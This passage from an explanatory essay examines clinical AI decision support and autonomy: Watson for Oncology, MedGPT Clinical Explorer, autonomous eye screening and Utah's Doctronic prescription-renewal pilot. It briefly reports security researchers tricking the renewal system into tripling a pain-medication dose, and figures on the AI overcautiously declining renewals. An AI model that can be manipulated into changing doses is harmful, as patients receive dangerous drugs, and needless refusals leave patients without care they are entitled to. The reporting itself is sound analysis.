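At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat in a room with five doctors while a television screen displayed Watson's output. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, told STAT that it would be humiliating for a senior doctor to keep pushing a different treatment when the screen showed survival rates for the recommended one. Lee considered this a benefit because it let junior doctors challenge senior colleagues with data. The display could also discourage a senior doctor who had a good reason to disagree. Watson had no more formal authority there than elsewhere, but refusing its advice in front of the patient was harder than dismissing it privately on a computer.

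Patients seem to have liked Watson's involvement. Lee and Lee (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Oncology Clinical Decision Support System for Multidisciplinary Teams*, surveyed cancer patients at a Korean hospital. Among those whose team used Watson, 86.8% reported a more positive perception after treatment, compared with 71.2% of those whose team did not. There is much less evidence about what patients do when their doctors and the software disagree. Some Korean patients with rectal cancer turned down a drug that both their doctors and Watson had recommended, because it was expensive and their insurance did not cover it.

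### MD Anderson's separate project

People often confuse Watson for Oncology with the Oncology Expert Advisor, which IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began developing in 2012. Both used Watson technology, but MD Anderson's doctors did not help train Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold with Memorial Sloan Kettering. *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017) reports that MD Anderson spent $62.1 million on its system and never used it in patient care.

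A university audit found that the project had skirted procurement rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures*. The auditors said their findings were not an opinion on the system's scientific basis or on how well it worked. IBM called the project a success, and BioWorld's *Watson Health uses ASCO as springboard in oncology sector* reported an accuracy of almost 90%. Neither the project's cancellation nor the audit shows whether the advice was safe.

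### What a different display could have fixed

Bevacizumab was dangerous for a man with severe bleeding, and it would have been just as dangerous if Watson had listed it alphabetically among five other drugs. The remedy was to make the software exclude the drug for bleeding patients and to test the software on enough of them. Different wording also could not have added the missing Chinese drugs or kept the advice current. Mark Kris, Memorial Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, said that a single conference presentation had changed the treatment of advanced lung cancer worldwide within a week, and that Watson could not change that fast.

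Changing how Watson displayed its advice also could not have fixed the lack of validation. Hospitals were already paying for Watson when Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018) wrote, in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, that nobody knew whether its advice matched guidelines or was valid outside the setting where it was developed. Without knowing this, a hospital could not tell whether its doctors should follow the software more often or less.

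The green label made a trial-proven treatment and a local preference look the same, and a better display could have helped. Norden suggested basing the advice on standard guidelines, adapted to each location, and marking Memorial Sloan Kettering's own approaches separately. IBM later added national guidelines. Separate marking would have let a doctor in Copenhagen discount an American preference without distrusting the rest of the advice. It would have been more useful than hiding which treatment the software preferred, because it would have given doctors a reason to accept some green items and question others.

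Watson's display also made little allowance for facts that might change. Zhou and colleagues describe a patient in China with lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended standard chemotherapy and radiotherapy, which could have let the tuberculosis spread and quickly kill the patient, so the doctors treated the tuberculosis first. For another patient, Watson advised against a drug combination because of one poor kidney test. The doctors repeated the test a week later, got a better result and gave the drugs. In both cases, Watson's advice was reasonable only under certain conditions. If the display had included advice such as "start once the tuberculosis is under control" or "repeat the kidney test before ruling this out", the doctors would have known from it what to check.

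### Advice with conditions attached

MedGPT Clinical Explorer, a newer adviser built on a medical language model, gives this kind of conditional advice. It lists several possible treatments, what the doctor must establish before starting each one, and what to do if the result is unfavourable (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*).

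One example is a 68-year-old whose lung cancer had probably returned after surgery and who also had scarred lungs and needed continuous oxygen. The system ranked cautious local radiotherapy first. It listed more intensive treatment as an option if tests showed that the patient's lungs could tolerate it, and gentler palliative care as the fallback. Like Watson, the system produced a ranked list with a preferred option, but it also gave the facts that would move each option up or down.

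Wang and colleagues tested the system with 250 physicians from 98 institutions. Each physician wrote treatment plans for nine difficult cases: three unaided, three with reference material from the knowledge base the system used, and three with the system. Twenty senior specialists had written six requirements for each of the 40 cases in the test, and each plan was scored out of 100 for how fully it met the requirements for its case.

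| Support | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4 |
| Reference material | 61.1 |
| MedGPT Clinical Explorer | 66.3 |

Reference material alone produced more than half of the improvement. The further 5.2 points came from what the system did with that material, including applying it to the patient and setting out the conditions. The experiment can't show how much the conditional form helped because it can't separate those two contributions. The biggest gains were in describing alternative treatments and when each would be suitable. The system's output emphasises the same things, so physicians could have raised their scores by copying it.

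The physicians did not copy all of the system's advice. Plans that the system wrote in the physicians' format were shorter and scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who had its help. The physicians may have rejected some of its advice for good reasons or, as Penda's clinical officers often did, failed to use advice that would have improved their plans.

The score measures how completely a plan covers the specialists' requirements. It is not an error rate, because a plan could meet five of the six and still include a drug that would harm the patient. Physicians' judgements of whether a plan was acceptable tended to rise with the score (a correlation of 0.67), which suggests that it captures something clinically useful. But nobody in the study received treatment, and some of the researchers worked for Medlinker, which helped develop the system. Wang and colleagues call for prospective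 studies of how the system affects treatment decisions and patient care, the kind of evidence that Watson lacked when hospitals began buying it.

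## Systems that decide without a clinician

In the lung cancer experiment, MedGPT Clinical Explorer wrote better plans alone than physicians wrote with its help, so it is unclear what the physicians added. If a clinician's review prevents harm, patients should do worse when the same software acts autonomously. The best-known autonomous systems have not yet allowed a clean test of this.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

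Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, often without early symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen for it without a clinician interpreting the images. Screening works in three steps:

1. A member of staff at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes.
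2. The software checks the quality of the photographs and asks for new ones if they are inadequate. Staff may use drops to widen the pupils.
3. The software reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, in which case the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not, in which case the patient should return for screening in 12 months.

The software gives a single answer, and nobody reviews the photographs before that answer takes effect. But it has little influence on treatment. A false alarm leads a specialist to examine a healthy eye, while a missed case is more serious because the patient may go another year without an exam.

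Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the device, and colleagues tested it at 10 primary care sites, comparing its results with a specialist reading centre's assessment of more detailed images. Among 819 patients with usable results, the software detected 173 of 198 cases (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 patients (89.5%). The trial measured accuracy, not how many people kept their sight. It also had no group in which a doctor checked the software's results, so it can't show how many of the 25 missed cases a doctor would have caught.

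A correct referral helps a patient only if the patient goes to the appointment. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues studied 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI eye exam at a diabetes clinic visit completed it, while 22% of those referred to a specialist in the usual way had an eye exam within six months. Of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result, 16 (64%) then saw a specialist.

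Combining the two trials roughly suggests that non-attendance would keep more patients from a specialist than missed detection would. Of 100 patients with retinopathy, the software would detect about 87 and miss 13. Of those 87, about 56 would reach a specialist and 31 would not attend. With ordinary referral, only 22 of the 100 would have an exam. The trials covered different age groups, so these are not estimates for a real clinic.

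On these figures, autonomous screening does more good than the usual arrangement, even though it misses some disease, because many patients would otherwise have had no exam. We can therefore learn little from this comparison about whether a doctor's review is worth having. A specialist who examines the whole eye may also notice glaucoma, which this software does not check for.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

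Utah has given software a more direct role in treatment. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot of AI prescription renewals with the telehealth company Doctronic (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*). The pilot is part of a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme that temporarily waives certain rules so that a company can test a product.

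The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's software to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug or change a dose. The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances but includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. The state later removed flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a headache drug.

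To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and blood tests. It approves the renewal or passes the request to a doctor. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the price as $4.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

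| Phase | Renewals | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% each month, afterwards |

The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 renewals, and the office must approve the move to phase 2. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a check of only 10% of cases, much less than the agreement requires.

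In phase 1, the software is not yet autonomous, because a physician must approve the renewal before the patient gets the drug. In phases 2 and 3, the patient gets the drug unless a pharmacist objects, though the screen might look the same as in phase 1.

### What the renewal results show

Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months, all from phase 1. Converted to 100 requests, they come to roughly this:

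| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, but the second approved | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician approved | 2 |
| AI did not approve and the physician agreed | 19 |
| AI did not approve and the physician thought it overcautious | 9 |

The company's figure of 97% agreement counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it. The first physician agreed with 91% of renewals. Some of this gap is ordinary disagreement between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

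However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug and the software did not find it, the reviewer could approve the renewal and the error would count as agreement. Automation bias could raise the figure further.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That should lower the rate of overcautious decisions from nine in every 100, but the system may also approve more renewals that doctors would have refused.

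Later data raise more concern about safety. Nonalgorithmic cites a report by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER, which found that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the reviewed renewals. If those 13 were among the completed renewals, both physicians disagreed on safety grounds with more than one in 50 of the renewals the AI completed.

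At that rate, 1,000 renewals in phase 3 would include about 20 that two doctors would have questioned. Reviewing a 10% sample would catch about two of them, after the patients had received the drugs. Most of the 20 might do no harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and put the risk in disputed cases at "minor-to-moderate" at most. But doctors were still approving every renewal, so this record does not show what would happen without them.

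### Missing information and outside objections

Some of the drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require blood tests. In a JAMA Internal Medicine critique described by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues found no public evidence that the software could access laboratory results or doctors' notes. They wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The software asks patients about their tests, but a patient may not know that one is overdue.

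The state considered this problem in May, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which compares the information available in the pilot with what clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair. Doctronic argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient, in which case a set of questions could be an improvement. The state's later slides list better access to health records among the changes to the pilot.

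Doctors' organisations have objected to the plan to remove advance review. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot. The American College of Physicians argued that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a drug complication. A doctor who only checks the AI's record of the conversation could miss these problems too, but she can at least call the patient before the drug goes out.

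Axios also reports that security researchers tricked the system behind the renewal service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication. The state responded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. That seems plausible because the software can only renew an existing dose, but it depends on the safeguards working.

### Where the pilot and the law stand

In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Fewer than 600 renewals had been completed by the end of September, so at most two groups of drugs could have reached the required 250. The first term of the agreement ended in October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision by the state. On November 19, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

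Utah has approved other pilots, including one in October that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne, although doctors must still review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). According to the state's FAQ, two physicians must initially approve each prescription. Before lighter review can begin, physicians and the AI must agree at least 95% of the time, and the software must not have missed any case that its rules should have blocked. Doctronic's results would pass a 95% test if either physician's approval counted, but fail if only the first physician's did.

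Federal law is less settled. Bressman argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that the renewal software is a medical device under the FDA's own guidance. The exemption for decision support covers software that advises a professional, so it would not cover software that sends renewals straight to a pharmacy. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The Associated Press reports in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

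A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Bressman reported in April 2026 that the bill had not left committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The federal government is also funding the development of autonomous clinical AI. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a project to build an autonomous heart failure agent that would have FDA authorisation.

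### AI alone, clinician alone and both together

Four of the clinician experiments can be used to compare AI alone with clinicians using it. Their measures differ, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Task | AI alone | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written diagnostic cases (Everett and colleagues) | 87% | 75% | 82–85% |
| Lung cancer plans (Wang and colleagues) | About 85 points | 53 | 66 |
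| Care of injured children (Mastrianni and colleagues) | 75%, set by the researchers | 55–56% | 64–68% |
| Complex sepsis cases (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 32% | 47% | 56%, with a single recommendation |

In the first three, clinicians did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. In the sepsis experiment, they did better than the AI.

The earlier model of joint accuracy explains both patterns. A clinician improves on the AI's accuracy only if she corrects more of its errors than she adds. In the model's terms, this means that

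(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*₀) × *q*₀ > *p* × (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *q*₁).

The left side is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and the clinician replaces its answer with a right one. The right side is the share in which the AI is right and she replaces its answer with a wrong one. As the AI becomes more accurate, she has fewer errors to correct and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

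Under the invented adoption rates, a clinician who sees a recommendation corrects 30% of the AI's errors and changes 4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Together they are more accurate than the AI alone if the AI is right less than about 88% of the time. For an option list, the threshold is about 82%, because she departs from the AI's top answer more often.

Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. When it gives a recommendation, the clinician corrects 30 of its 100 errors and introduces 36 of her own, so the total rises to 106. But if the errors she corrects do more than 1.2 times as much harm on average as the ones she introduces, patients are still better off with her review. This could easily happen if she is good at noticing serious mistakes, such as a drug that would be dangerous for the patient, and her own errors are mostly second-best choices.

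There are other reasons not to conclude from the table that autonomous AI would be safer in practice. Researchers chose the cases and supplied the history and test results, so clinicians had little chance to notice that something was missing. Software that renews prescriptions has to get this information from the patient.

Small tests also miss rare errors. A dangerous mistake that occurs once in 2,000 renewals has about a 12% chance of appearing among 250 patients, and a 46% chance among 1,250, so Utah could complete its first two phases without seeing it. A software fault can repeat for every similar patient until someone notices, while a doctor's mistake usually affects one patient.

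Utah could test the value of review by having physicians check a randomly chosen half of the renewals before they reach the pharmacy and the other half soon afterwards, with the same software and rules for both. The state would need many patients to detect a difference in injuries, but it could learn much sooner how often the advance check stopped a renewal that two independent doctors considered unsafe.

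### Who is responsible for a mistake

Supporters of autonomous devices argue that autonomy makes responsibility clearer. The maker of the retinopathy software had to show that its results were accurate without a doctor's help. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for failures and carry insurance to cover it.

With decision support, the maker can point to the clinician who made the final decision, much as Memorial Sloan Kettering did when defending Watson. This is reasonable if the doctor has the time and information to judge the advice. A doctor who reviews 200 AI renewals a day at one minute each spends more than three hours on them. If one in 50 is wrong, she has to find the four errors among 200, and attention tends to fail at this kind of task. She may then be blamed for errors she had little chance of preventing,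 because the system was labelled as support.

Utah's pilot shows that removing the clinician does not automatically make the maker responsible. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, which, according to the state's FAQ, ensures "an accountable practitioner behind every order". But under the agreement, the state will not discipline a physician for unprofessional conduct merely because she is the named prescriber, provided she had no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

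Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance. According to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues found that the company's terms of service denied any doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The state's FAQ now prohibits companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. It is unclear how much this would help a patient whose damages were capped or who had to go to arbitration.

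Defenders of clinician review reply that compensation comes after the injury, while a reviewer can prevent it. No test covers every combination of diseases, drugs and circumstances. For example, the doctors overruled Watson's advice for the lung cancer patient with tuberculosis. An autonomous system can pass unusual cases to a doctor, as Doctronic's does, but only if it detects that they are unusual.

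This is a strong argument for having reviewers who can see information the software lacks and have time to use it, but a weaker one for having reviewers who see only the software's summary. In the San Francisco overdose, a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse could each have stopped the order, but none did.

Liability could help determine where a doctor's review is worth its cost. A company that pays for the injuries its software causes has a reason to keep doctors involved wherever they prevent enough harm. If it can cap those payments or pass them to a doctor who barely sees the case, it has less reason to pay for careful review or make its software safer.
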